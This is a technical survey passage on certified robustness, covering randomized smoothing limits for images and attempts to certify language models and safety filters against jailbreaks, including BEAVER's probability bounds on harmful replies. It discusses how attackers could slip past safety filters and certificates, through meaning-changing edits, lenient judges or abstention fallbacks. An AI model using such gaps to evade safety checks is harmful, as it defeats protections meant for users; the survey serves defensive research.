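In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) assume that the noise in each value is drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution, with standard deviation σ, and that the certifier knows only the vote shares of the top two classes. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the values in the picture. With two classes, it returns "cat" if the noise has raised the total by no more than $s$, where $s$ is set so that "cat" wins a share $p$ of the votes.

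The total noise $S$ has variance $d\sigma^2$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its mean, gives

$$1-p = \Pr(S \ge s) \le \frac{d\sigma^2}{2s^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \le \frac{\sigma\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{2(1-p)}}.$$

An attacker who adds ε to every value raises the total by $\varepsilon d$, and "cat" loses its majority once $\varepsilon d$ exceeds $s$. A certificate based on vote shares alone must allow for this classifier, so its ℓ∞ radius cannot exceed

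$$\frac{s}{d} \le \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2d(1-p)}}.$$

The attack's effect on the total grows with $d$, while the noise in the total grows only with $\sqrt{d}$, because independent noise partly cancels. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes, this limits the certified perturbation to 2.3 brightness steps. Gaussian noise certifies 0.76, so no other independent noise of the same strength could certify more than about three times as much. Uniform noise could certify no more than 0.003 of a step.

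Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They allow any fixed noise distribution that protects every base classifier whose top class leads the runner-up by more than a chosen gap. Shifting such noise by a permitted attack must be hard to detect, because otherwise a detector of the shift could serve as the base classifier, and the attack would change its answer. They prove that for ℓ∞ the noise variance in at least 99% of the values must grow in proportion to $\varepsilon^2 d$. As $d$ grows, smoothing therefore can't do much better than dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by $\sqrt{d}$.

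*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit that holds even if the noise distribution varies freely from one input to another. The paper assumes that the certifier uses only the probability of the right class under noise. It also assumes that the smoothing is useful, meaning that for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier has noticeably different vote shares on them. Unless the vote is very one-sided, the certified ℓ∞ radius then shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the ℓ2 radius cannot grow with $d$. The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions and uses known limits on how faithfully such a map can preserve distances.

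These theorems give the rate at which the radius declines more precisely than the radius for an image of a given size. For an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet and a vote of 75% to 25%, Blum and colleagues' inequality requires noise of at least about 0.6 per value, while Gaussian smoothing needs 18. The inequality alone therefore does not rule out a much better noise distribution at this size, although nobody has found one.

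### A second set of votes

Yang and colleagues point out that their theorem need not apply to a certifier that collects more information about the base classifier. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this by taking a second set of votes under a different noise distribution. On ImageNet, the second distribution includes only the shorter noise vectors.

An ordinary smoothing certificate must hold even if the classifier is a half-space whose boundary lies only 2.3σ from the image. Typical Gaussian noise on ImageNet has a length of 388σ, so that classifier would make mistakes even on noise that is shorter than usual. If the real classifier makes no mistakes on this shorter noise, the certifier can rule out the half-space and prove a larger radius.

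Li and colleagues prove that if a classifier is right for essentially all of the shorter noise vectors, and the input dimension $d$ is large enough, the method certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least $0.02\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$. This guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ for any number of pixels above that threshold, or about 2.5 brightness steps on a 0–255 scale at σ = 0.5. The result holds for a noise distribution whose length varies widely, unlike that of Gaussian noise.

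The theorems of Kumar and Yang do not apply to it because it uses vote shares from more than one distribution. Blum's theorem does not apply because the larger radius holds only for classifiers that make no mistakes near the picture, not for every base classifier.

In practice, sampling error removes most of the gain, since even with 50,000 unanimous votes, the classifier can be proved right on only about 99.985% of the shorter noise. With 100,000 copies split between the two distributions, the certified accuracy of the best-trained ImageNet model rose from 19.1% to 22.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, and from 8.5% to 10.4% at 3.0. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with strong training does as well or slightly better.

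### Masking the picture

In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) try to reduce how much of each picture needs protection by splitting the noise budget between two noisy versions of it. A small network uses the first version to predict a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each value in the picture, that fades out irrelevant parts. The program multiplies the original picture by the mask, adds fresh noise to make the second version, and combines both versions before classifying.

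An attacker who can change every value by up to ε can move the masked image by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ in ℓ2 distance, where $w$ is the mask, compared with $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ for the full image. The second look can therefore use less noise. If the mask keeps a quarter of the image, the combined image has about 37% less noise in that quarter than with ordinary smoothing, for the same guarantee. If the mask keeps everything, combining the looks gives the ordinary noise level. Masking doesn't help against an ℓ2 attacker, who can put the whole perturbation in the part that remains visible.

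The noise in the second look depends on the first, so the method falls outside the assumptions of Kumar and Blum. But it doesn't improve on the $1/\sqrt{d}$ rate that Yang and colleagues proved. Its radius formula still divides by $\sqrt{d}$, and the first look still needs heavy noise. The gain comes from giving the classifier a clearer image, so that more votes go to the correct class.

The gain from masking is large when the relevant part of the image is small. When the task was to decide whether a mouth is slightly open in 160 × 160 face photographs, masking raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 79.3% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004, about one brightness step. On ImageNet, where the object often fills the frame, masking raised it only from 21.7% to 23.1% at a radius of 0.005, which corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.94. Carlini and colleagues certified 29.5% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 without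 a mask, so a better denoiser and classifier helped more than masking did.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues extended the method from two looks to a long series of denoising steps, each guided by the original image, and this version does apply to ℓ2. At σ = 2.0, it raised the share of images certified at any radius from 26.8% to 32.0%. An earlier multi-step method without guidance reached 31.2%, or two fewer of the 250 test images.

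### Shrinking the picture

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduce the number of dimensions before adding noise. A simple version of this averages each 7 × 7 block of an ImageNet picture to make a 32 × 32 thumbnail, then smooths the thumbnail. An attacker who changes every original value by at most ε also changes every average by at most ε, so the certifier can divide the ℓ2 radius by 55 instead of 388. A radius of 0.5 for the thumbnail then certifies changes of up to 2.3 brightness steps in every value of the original.

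Averaging 49 values divides the standard deviation of independent noise by seven, so smoothing the thumbnail with σ = 0.5 is equivalent to adding noise with σ = 3.5 to the full picture and then averaging. That is as much noise as the theorems of Kumar and Blum require, but the thumbnail may still be recognizable. The theorem of Yang does not apply because the method does not meet its usefulness condition. Two pictures that differ in one colour value by the full range are at an ℓ∞ distance of 1, and the condition requires smoothing to preserve that difference. This is quite demanding for ℓ∞, since few tasks depend on a single colour value, although Yang and colleagues call the condition very mild. The main drawback of the method is that the classifier must distinguish 1,000 classes using noisy thumbnails.

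### Choosing a different perturbation set

These limits apply to attackers who can change every input value independently. Many realistic changes have far fewer degrees of freedom. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* lists geometric transformations among the changes that smoothing can already handle.

If an attacker can only brighten or darken the whole picture by some amount $b$, the certifier can add random noise to $b$ alone and count votes as usual. This noise has one dimension, so the certified shift is not divided by $\sqrt{d}$. With σ = 0.2 and 99% of the votes, the certificate covers a shift of 0.47, or 119 brightness steps, in every value at once, provided no value is cut off at black or white. Rotation also has one parameter, but a certifier must bound the small errors from software recomputing the pixels.

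None of the three theorems applies here, because the perturbation set is no longer a ball in 150,528 dimensions. But the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who brightens the picture and also changes one pixel in some other way.

### White-box verifiers and many inputs

A white-box verifier can work with the ℓ∞ set directly, without the loss from converting an ℓ2 radius. The three theorems don't apply to it, because it uses the weights instead of vote shares. But the number of input values still matters. Suppose a neuron in the first layer reads all $d$ values with random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. If every value can change by ε, the neuron's output can change by about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. For one brightness step, that is 0.17 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 1.2 on an ImageNet picture.

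As the ranges widen, more neurons become unstable and the bounds loosen. In a convolutional network, each early neuron takes input from only a small patch, so the ranges widen more slowly with each layer.

The radii that researchers choose reflect this difficulty. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses the same seven-layer design throughout, with an ℓ∞ radius of up to 0.3 for handwritten digits (784 values), up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet (64 × 64 pixels). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also uses 1/255 for ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64, and the verification contest uses it for vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Input size is only part of the reason for the smaller radii, because the digits are also an easier task.

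### Why the radii do not fit on one scale

The table lists some published results with the size of each network and its input. The last column gives how many brightness steps every input value can change by at once, assuming ImageNet images are 224 × 224 pixels.

| Work | Network | Input values | Radius | Certified accuracy | Steps in every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 857 million parameters | 150,528 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 71.1% | 0.33 |
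| Carlini and colleagues | 857 million parameters | 150,528 | ℓ2, 2.0 | 29.5% | 1.3 |
| Lyu and colleagues | ResNet-50 with mask | 150,528 | ℓ∞, 0.005 | 23.1% | 1.3 |
| *LipNeXt* | 2 billion parameters | 150,528 | ℓ2, 1.0 | 22.4% | 0.66 |
| Ladner and colleagues | Seven layers | 3,072 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 66.0% | 2 |
| Ladner and colleagues | Seven layers | 3,072 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.5% | 8 |

The last column can't be used to rank the results, because it ignores most of what an ℓ2 certificate covers. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a single value to change by 127 steps of 1/255, whereas an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows at most eight. Converting in the other direction also loses most of the coverage, because an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or 0.03. The tasks differ too, since ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

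Even on one dataset, which of two networks is more robust can depend on the distance. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 network with a limited Lipschitz constant that has a certified accuracy of 42.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which implies at least 42.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. An attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 left 68.8% of images correctly classified. The network's true robust accuracy near that radius could therefore be above or below the 62.7% that a network trained for ℓ∞ certification achieved at 2/255. At 8/255, the Lipschitz network is clearly less robust than another network trained for ℓ∞, because an attack reduced its accuracy to 21.0%, while the other network had a certified accuracy of 35.3%.

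## What can be certified about a language model

Certified radii for images limit how far colour values can move, and text has no equivalent. A pixel can be brightened by one step in 255, but the smallest edit to a sentence replaces, adds or removes a whole token, and adding Gaussian noise to a word does not produce another word.

Small edits can also change the right answer. Adding "not" to a review can reverse its verdict, so a classifier that kept its answer would be wrong. Researchers can assume that every picture within the certified radius still shows the same object, but even a one-word limit on text may allow edits that change the right answer.

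A language model's output is a further obstacle because it is a sequence of tokens, not a class. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, treating every possible 20-token reply as a class would give about 10⁹⁴ classes. Noisy copies of a prompt would rarely produce the same reply twice, so no reply would win a majority, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* calls smoothing essentially useless in this form. White-box verifiers have a similar difficulty because each token depends partly on the earlier ones, so a proof about the whole reply has to follow every branch the reply could take.

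### Counting the tokens that changed

A program can smooth a text classifier by making random edits to the text instead of adding Gaussian noise. It hides, deletes or replaces tokens, then runs the model on many edited copies and counts the votes. The certificate covers changes up to a certain number of tokens instead of up to a certain distance.

Hiding tokens gives the simplest proof. Suppose that a text has $N$ tokens and that each copy shows the model a random selection of $k$ of them. An attacker replaces $r$ tokens. If the selection happens to leave out all $r$, the model sees exactly what it would have seen in the original text, so it gives the same answer. The probability of this is

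$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The attack can therefore change the model's answer on at most a share $1-\rho$ of the copies. If the top class has a share $p$ of the votes on the original text, it keeps its majority whenever $p - (1-\rho)$ is above one half, which means

$$p > \tfrac{3}{2} - \rho.$$

If a text has 100 tokens and the model receives 10 at a time, ρ is 0.9 for one replaced token, and 60% of the votes are enough for a certificate. For six replaced tokens, ρ is 0.52 and the requirement rises to about 98%. For seven, ρ is 0.47, and no certificate is possible because the condition would require more than 100% of the votes.

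The certifier estimates $p$ from samples, as with images. The proof assumes only that hidden tokens cannot influence the model. But for a single replaced token, ρ is $1 - k/N$, so the method cannot certify anything unless it hides more than half of the text. A model that works only when most of a sentence is visible cannot get a certificate this way.

### Training a model to read with gaps

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to recognise harmful requests from fragments. They take a vote on whether the model refuses or complies. They hide a token by preventing other tokens from attending to it, because deleting it would shift the positions of the rest, and a mask symbol would be unfamiliar to the model. They always leave the system's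 own instructions visible because they assume the attacker controls only the user's text.

With 70% of the tokens visible, a gradient-based attack's success rate fell from 84.2% against the original model to 1.2%. Accuracy on harmless questions fell from 96.5% to 94.1%. These results are experimental and don't depend on the certificate.

The certificate has an error. The theorem requires the top class to lead the runner-up by more than $1 - 2\rho$, but its proof gives $2 - 2\rho$, which for two classes is the condition derived above. When 70% of the tokens are visible, any one replaced token appears in 70% of the copies. If the model complied whenever it saw that token, a single edit would change the majority vote. Cheng and colleagues describe such a model in arguing that their bound cannot be improved.

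The table compares the reported median radius with the largest radius the proof allows when every vote agrees. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens visible | MMLU accuracy | Reported median radius | Most the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 40% | 62.4% | 18 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
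| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |

Even under the theorem's looser condition, 100,000 unanimous votes with 70% of the tokens visible would certify at most seven edits, but the main results give an average of 14.6. The paper also calls its guarantee deterministic, although it depends on sampled votes with α = 0.001.

The method could still be useful with few tokens visible. A developer might use the smoothed model only to decide whether to refuse, and let an ordinary model write the answer from the full text. The smoothed model's poor exam results would then matter less than how often it refused harmless requests.

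### Filling the gaps with synonyms

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) replace the hidden words with synonyms so that the model reads a complete sentence. They tested the method on ChatGPT-3.5 through queries alone, with 1,000 altered copies of each text and an error probability of 5%. The average certified radius was 1.58 words for the sentiment of film reviews, 3.51 for the topic of news articles and 1.16 for mathematical word problems. Plain masking gave 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

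The ordinary accuracy figures come from a different model, the open-weight Vicuna, which classified 91.0% of the reviews and 84.3% of the articles correctly with smoothing. The paper gives no accuracy for Vicuna without smoothing, so the loss in accuracy is unknown.

Several steps in the method weaken its guarantee. For example, the proof requires that hiding a word remove all information about it, but the program fills the gap with a synonym, which carries some of that information. If an attacker replaces "thoughtful" with "polite" and the program then hides that position, it fills the gap with a synonym of "polite" instead of a synonym of "thoughtful". The attack can therefore change the model's input even in copies that the proof treats as identical.

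Wang and colleagues also multiply $1-\rho$ by a factor γ, because not every copy with a visible change will switch its vote. A sound γ would have to hold for whichever words the attacker changes. They set it to roughly $p$, which assumes that the attacker's words matter no more than any others. In the example with 100 tokens, 10 of them visible, and 80% of the votes, this approximation raises the certified radius from three words to four. But an attacker would pick the words that most affect the classification. Copies that show those words probably vote for the right class more often than average, so the attack could switch more votes than the approximation allows.

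The proof does not cover two further steps. Before the program adds noise, a language model shortens the text to its most important words, and the radius counts changes to this shortened version. One edit to the original could change which words the model keeps. The program also discards altered copies whose meaning seems too far from the rest, and it might discard different copies for the attacked text. The results are therefore better treated as estimates of robustness than as guarantees.

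### From a reply to a decision

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* gives two other ways to turn replies into votes, besides the judge described earlier that labels each reply harmful or harmless. A robot's controller can map each reply to one of a fixed list of commands, such as "gripper open". A judge can also group replies that mean the same thing, and the largest group wins.

When replies are labeled harmful or harmless, the smoothed system returns only a label, not a reply. A certificate for "harmless" guarantees that most replies to noisy versions of the input would still get that label. It does not guarantee that any particular reply is harmless. If 60% of the replies are labeled harmless, the other 40% could be harmful.

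If the certificate covers only what the judge will decide, the judge can be as unreliable as it likes, because the theorem treats the model and the judge as one function. Its errors matter when someone wants to draw a conclusion about actual harm. Suppose that a share $p$ of replies is harmless and that the judge mislabels either kind with probability ε. The share it labels harmless is then

$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

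If $q$ is above one half and ε is below one half, $p$ is at least $q$. The paper concludes that the radius computed from the judge's votes is valid even if the judge's error rate is unknown.

This depends on the errors being symmetric. Suppose a judge never mislabels a harmless reply but misses half of the harmful ones. If 90% of replies are harmless, it labels 95% harmless, so $q$ is larger than $p$. With σ = 0.5, the radius computed from its votes is 0.82, while the true share supports only 0.64. The judge is wrong about 5% of replies, so a low overall error rate is not enough to make the radius valid. A capable attacker would also aim for harmful replies that look harmless.

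The experiments added noise to the image and kept the text fixed, so the certificates for LLaVA 1.6 do not cover rewordings of the request. One of the plotted prompts could not be certified because the model mostly gave harmful replies to it even under random noise. The paper describes choosing a suitable noise distribution for prompts as an open problem.

### Noise on text and image together

When a picture and its caption are certified separately, each certificate assumes that the other input stays the same. An attacker who can change both may therefore get past both certificates.

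Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, prove a guarantee that covers changes to a picture and its text together. They add Gaussian noise to the picture and replace text tokens at random. In the proof for pictures alone, the ratio between the noise densities of the altered and original inputs sets the boundary of the worst-case classifier, which is flat. With both kinds of noise, this ratio is the text's ratio multiplied by the picture's. Each noisy text therefore has its own flat boundary, and these boundaries are parallel, each shifted by an amount that depends on the text's ratio. A single number fixes the position of them all, and a program can find it in less than a second.

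They applied the method to LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels a picture and its text "safe" or "unsafe". They built a test set of 400 memes in which the picture and the text are each safe alone but unsafe together. When the attacker could only add tokens to the end of the text, the method certified an average of 3.07 added tokens. With one added token, it also certified an average ℓ2 radius of 3.76 for the picture, compared with 3.99 from smoothing the picture alone. When the attacker could change any token, the average fell to 0.33 tokens, so the method could not certify even one edit for most memes.

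That figure is low partly because a small edit can change what a text means. In one example, replacing "love" with "hate" in a caption changes the filter's decision about the meme. No method should certify that a decision will stay the same after an edit that changes the meaning this much.

These radii also depend on an unusual decision rule. The smoothed filter returns "unsafe" if more than 0.0046% of noisy copies, or about one in 22,000, receive that label, rather than taking a majority vote. The noise replaces each added token with probability 0.25, so it overwrites all $d$ of them with probability $0.25^d$. For one token this is 25%, so a majority vote could not certify even one added token. The lower threshold allows certification up to seven tokens, because $0.25^7$ is about 0.006%, which is still above the threshold. The same rule adds 3.91σ to the certified radius of a picture, which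 is a large part of the averages above.

A low threshold suits a filter that should not miss anything, but the filter must then almost never label harmless inputs unsafe under noise. Delattre and colleagues report that accuracy falls from 100% to 94.0% with moderate noise on the picture and on added tokens, and to 33.8% when the noise can replace any token. Since the figures start at 100%, they seem to cover only unsafe inputs that the filter already labelled correctly, and they do not measure how many harmless inputs the low threshold would block.

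The averages come from about 100 examples on which at least one method could certify something. At a picture radius of 0.5 with three added tokens, certified accuracy was 38%. An attack designed for the smoothed filter broke no certificates in a test on 20 examples. Certifying each example with 10,000 noisy copies took about 500 seconds on one H100 graphics processor.

### A ball of numbers and a set of sentences

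White-box methods avoid random edits by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens or whole sentences inside a model. An embedding can change by a small amount, so a verifier can compute bounds over a ball or box around it, as it does for an image.

Almost every point in the ball corresponds to no text, while real rewordings may lie outside it. In the experiments on BERT-tiny, the ball contained no other word. If the verifier works on the embeddings of individual tokens, it also fixes the number of tokens, so a rewording with an extra word is not in the same space. Such a certificate therefore rules out only failures that users could not cause by typing.

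*NLP Verification* (2024) calls this mismatch the embedding gap and proposes measuring it with a program that rewords the original sentences and counts how many of the rewordings' embeddings fall inside the verified region. Researchers can then shape the region around these rewordings instead of drawing a ball of arbitrary size.

A larger region may include sentences with a different meaning. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, compared how far sentence embeddings move under edits that preserve the meaning and edits that change it. For long paragraphs, edits that changed the meaning moved the embedding further in 98% to 100% of cases. For short adversarial queries, they did so in only 20% to 30%. In the remaining cases, a ball large enough to hold all the harmless rewordings would also include a sentence with a changed meaning, so proving that the decision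 is constant throughout the ball would prove that the model gets that sentence wrong. Even when edits that change the meaning do move the embedding further, the guarantee covers only rewordings listed in advance.

### A small classifier behind a large model

The annual verification contest has a language benchmark, safeNLP, in which a large pretrained model turns each sentence into an embedding that a much smaller network classifies. The tools verify only the small network, so their proofs leave out the large model. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the small network has about 4,000 parameters, 30 inputs and no operations more difficult than ReLU. For two of the benchmark's instances in 2026, Ladner and colleagues list times from about a tenth of a second to 11 seconds.

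Write $E$ for the large model, $h$ for the classifier and $B$ for a box of embeddings. The verifier proves that

$$h(z) = c \quad\text{for every } z \in B.$$

For a sentence $s$, this implies that the whole pipeline returns $c$ if $E(s)$ lies in $B$. A program can check this condition for any particular sentence by running the large model, but it could then just as easily run the classifier and get the answer directly. Covering all rewordings of a sentence, including those nobody has written down, would require a proof that $E$ maps every one of them into $B$. That proof would involve reasoning about how a transformer responds to discrete changes in its input, which the contest's tools do not do.

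The proof still has some value because it rules out regions inside the box where the classifier behaves differently, which testing a finite number of sentences cannot do. If the classifier makes a safety decision, a developer can fix such a region before any sentence falls in it. But nearly all the pipeline's complexity is in the embedding model, so quick proofs for safeNLP are not evidence that verifiers can handle language models.

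### Bounding the probability of a bad reply

Robustness certificates concern whether a decision changes when the input changes. A language model's output can also vary when the input stays the same. The model samples each token from a probability distribution, so a model that usually refuses a request may still comply once in twenty attempts.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute guaranteed limits on the probability that the reply to one fixed prompt passes a check. The check can be any program that always gives the same verdict on the same text, such as a search for leaked email addresses. BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies and repeats three steps:

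1. It picks the most probable beginning of a reply that it has not yet explored.
2. If that reply is unfinished, it runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and adds each continuation to the tree.
3. If the reply is complete, it runs the check and adds the reply's probability to the total for passes or failures.

Suppose a reply begins with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and with "No" with probability 0.3. After "Yes" the reply ends with probability 0.9, so the complete reply "Yes" has probability 0.54. If "Yes" passes the check, the model's reply passes with probability at least 0.54. After "No" the reply ends with probability 0.8, so the complete reply "No" has probability 0.24. If "No" fails the check, the model's reply passes with probability at most 0.76. The remaining 0.22 belongs to replies that the program has not explored. Further steps shrink it, and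 the bounds are valid whenever the user stops.

By choosing the most probable beginning each time, BEAVER explores as few beginnings as possible. To settle every reply with a probability above some tolerance, any such method must explore every beginning more probable than that tolerance, and BEAVER explores no others.

The tests covered five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers combined ordinary test prompts with system instructions written to make the model misbehave, and limited replies to 16 or 32 tokens. The table gives results for 300 such prompts in the toxic-language test. The first three columns of figures are average shares of the total probability of all replies. A prompt is "risky" if the program proved that toxic replies make up more than 10% of the probability, and "safe" if it proved that they make up at most 10%.

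| Model | Proved non-toxic | Proved toxic | Unresolved | Risky / safe / undecided prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.4% | 9.2% | 22.4% | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.6% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.1% | 68.3% | 28.6% | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.4% | 60.6% | 39.0% | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.2% | 76.3% | 21.5% | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes, and the largest model needed only two graphics processors. No other deterministic guarantee discussed so far covers the full output of a language model this large. The method can do this because it runs the model normally and adds up probabilities, without bounding any layer, so attention and normalization cause no difficulty.

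The method needs the probability of every possible next token, which is more than a text-only interface returns but less than full access to the weights. Wadhwa and colleagues say that it works for open-weight models and for developers testing their own models, but not for outsiders testing a closed one.

In the paper's main comparison, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as sampling did. But the sampling method also had to give deterministic bounds, so it could count only the exact probability of the replies it had drawn. Sampling would do much better with ordinary statistics, which allow a small chance of error. If three quarters of the replies to a prompt are toxic, a dozen samples will normally be enough to show that the prompt is risky, with a one in a thousand chance of error. A dozen replies of 32 tokens take at most 384 runs of the model, compared with BEAVER's average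 of 511 on Llama-3.3-70B. BEAVER's advantage is certainty and repeatability more than reduced computation.

The probability in the unresolved column also limits what the bounds can establish about rare replies. Wadhwa and colleagues emphasise that sampling misses improbable failures, but if a fifth of the probability is unresolved, the program cannot rule out even a failure that occurs once in a thousand replies. Longer replies make this worse, because the number of possible beginnings grows with every token.

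BEAVER also analyzed two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It examined cases where the code drafted in the reasoning was secure. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, it proved that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of containing insecure code, a risk that reading the reasoning would not have revealed.

### Certificates over a stated distribution of prompts

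A BEAVER certificate covers one prompt exactly as written. Changing even a comma changes the probabilities, so the calculation has to start again. To make a claim about many prompts, researchers define a distribution of prompts, draw a sample from it and use it to bound the failure rate for the whole distribution.

The statistics are the same as in smoothing. Suppose that a tester draws 300 prompts at random, gets one reply to each and finds no failures. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate is then

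$$1 - \alpha^{1/300},$$

or 1.0% for α = 0.05. This takes only query access and a judge, and the size of the model affects nothing but the price of each reply. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, Chaudhary and others have used statistical certificates of this general kind since 2024 for bias and for how well models understand facts they are given. Later work extended them to risks in long conversations and to the way AI agents choose tools.

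In a related method from 2026, Nazeri and colleagues calculate a sound lower bound on the probability that a model produces harmful content. This bound can prove that a model is unsafe, but it can't prove that a model is safe because the true probability may be higher.

Wadhwa and colleagues combine the two levels by drawing 300 prompts at random and running BEAVER on each. For every model, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy test are risky, meaning that the model reveals an address from a leaked collection more than 10% of the time. For insecure code, the figure is at least 27% for every model. For toxic language, it ranges from at least 14% for Qwen3-4B to between 83% and 90% for the three worst models. These results contradict the researchers' claim in the introduction that the figure is at least 42% for all tasks and models.

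The distribution behind these figures is a finite list. It pairs each of 50 requests (32 for code) with 100 to 200 sets of hostile instructions, for at most 10,000 prompts per task. At the reported speed of 300 prompts in 25 minutes, BEAVER could check the entire list in about 14 hours, which would eliminate sampling error.

An attacker who searches for failures can find them even when the failure rate over a distribution is low. If 1% of 10,000 prompts fail, 100 prompts work for the attacker, who needs only one and can also write new prompts outside those 10,000. A smoothing certificate for three changed tokens covers every choice of those tokens, while neither BEAVER nor a statistical certificate covers every choice of even one.

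Some researchers prefer to bound a model's failure rate over a distribution of prompts. A certificate for a few changed tokens covers a tiny neighbourhood of one prompt, while a distribution can include paraphrases, role-play and long hostile instructions that share hardly any tokens. A robustness certificate can also hold for a model that is consistently wrong, whereas a bound on the failure rate concerns the behaviour people care about. Wadhwa and colleagues add that anyone can remove the filters around an open-weight model, so a buyer needs to know how the model behaves without them. They suggest that developers publish a certified rate of risky prompts with each model, and a company could then recompute the rate for the prompts it expects to receive.

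## Whether the certificate covers the system in use

Each method certifies a particular function, which may differ from the one computed by the system that answers users. Smoothing certifies a vote over noisy copies of the input. A verifier certifies the network it receives, usually treated as a function on exact real numbers. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, documentation from the Vanderbilt University group behind the contest tool NNV, points out that conformal inference, the statistical method mentioned earlier, keeps the original network but gives up the worst-case guarantee.

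### Serving the vote

A company that wants the protection of a smoothing certificate has to add noise and count votes on every request. If the certifier used a denoiser, the service needs the same one. The certificate doesn't cover the base classifier $f$ on its own. Suppose $f$ labels the cat picture "dog" and gets every other picture right. One exact picture has probability zero under Gaussian noise, so $f$ labels every noisy copy "cat" and the smoothed classifier gets a large radius. A service that runs $f$ once per request still answers "dog" for the original picture. The same holds if $f$ mislabels a million nearby pictures that an attacker has listed.

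Voting with 100 copies also costs a hundred times as much as one ordinary run. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that is about 1.5 cents per vote, at the price estimated earlier of $15 for 100,000 copies.

### Errors over many requests

With α = 0.001, each certificate has a chance of at most one in a thousand of overstating the vote share. This hardly matters for a published table, because among 500 test pictures the expected number of bad certificates is at most half of one. A service that certifies a million inputs could issue up to 1,000. If the errors are independent and each has the full probability α, the chance that at least one of $N$ certificates is bad is

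$$1-(1-\alpha)^N,$$

which is 63% for 1,000 inputs and 99.995% for 10,000. The true figures are probably lower, since an overstated vote share does harm only if the decision really changes within the stated radius, and most smoothed networks are robust somewhat beyond it.

The certifier can keep the total chance of error over a million inputs at 0.001 by setting α to one in a billion for each input. This reduces the largest certifiable radius only slightly with 100,000 copies, but with 100 copies it falls from 1.50σ to 0.89σ.

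The chance of error also grows when someone repeats the procedure on one input and keeps the best result. If a vendor runs it 1,000 times per picture and publishes the largest radius, the guarantee no longer holds, so an auditor should fix the number of runs in advance.

### When the service abstains

A service that samples its votes abstains when they are too close, so within the certified radius it is guaranteed only to give the right answer or abstain, apart from a small chance of error. With 100 noisy copies of the input and α = 0.001, the winning class needs at least 67 votes to avoid abstention if only two classes receive any.

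In the earlier example with 99,000 votes out of 100,000 and σ = 0.5, an attacker who moves the picture by 1.0 stays inside the certified radius, but the theorem guarantees "cat" only 61% of the votes there. In the worst case, a service that draws 100 copies would abstain about 85% of the time, while one that draws 1,000 would nearly always answer. With 100 copies, the service answers reliably only up to a distance of about 0.7.

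When the smoothed classifier abstains, the guarantee depends on what the service does next. If the service falls back on the base classifier, an attacker can force an abstention and get an answer that no certificate covers. Drawing more noisy copies of the input preserves the guarantee but lets the attacker make each request more expensive. Sending the case to a person also preserves the guarantee, but is more expensive still. The choice is easier for a safety filter, which can treat an abstention as a refusal.

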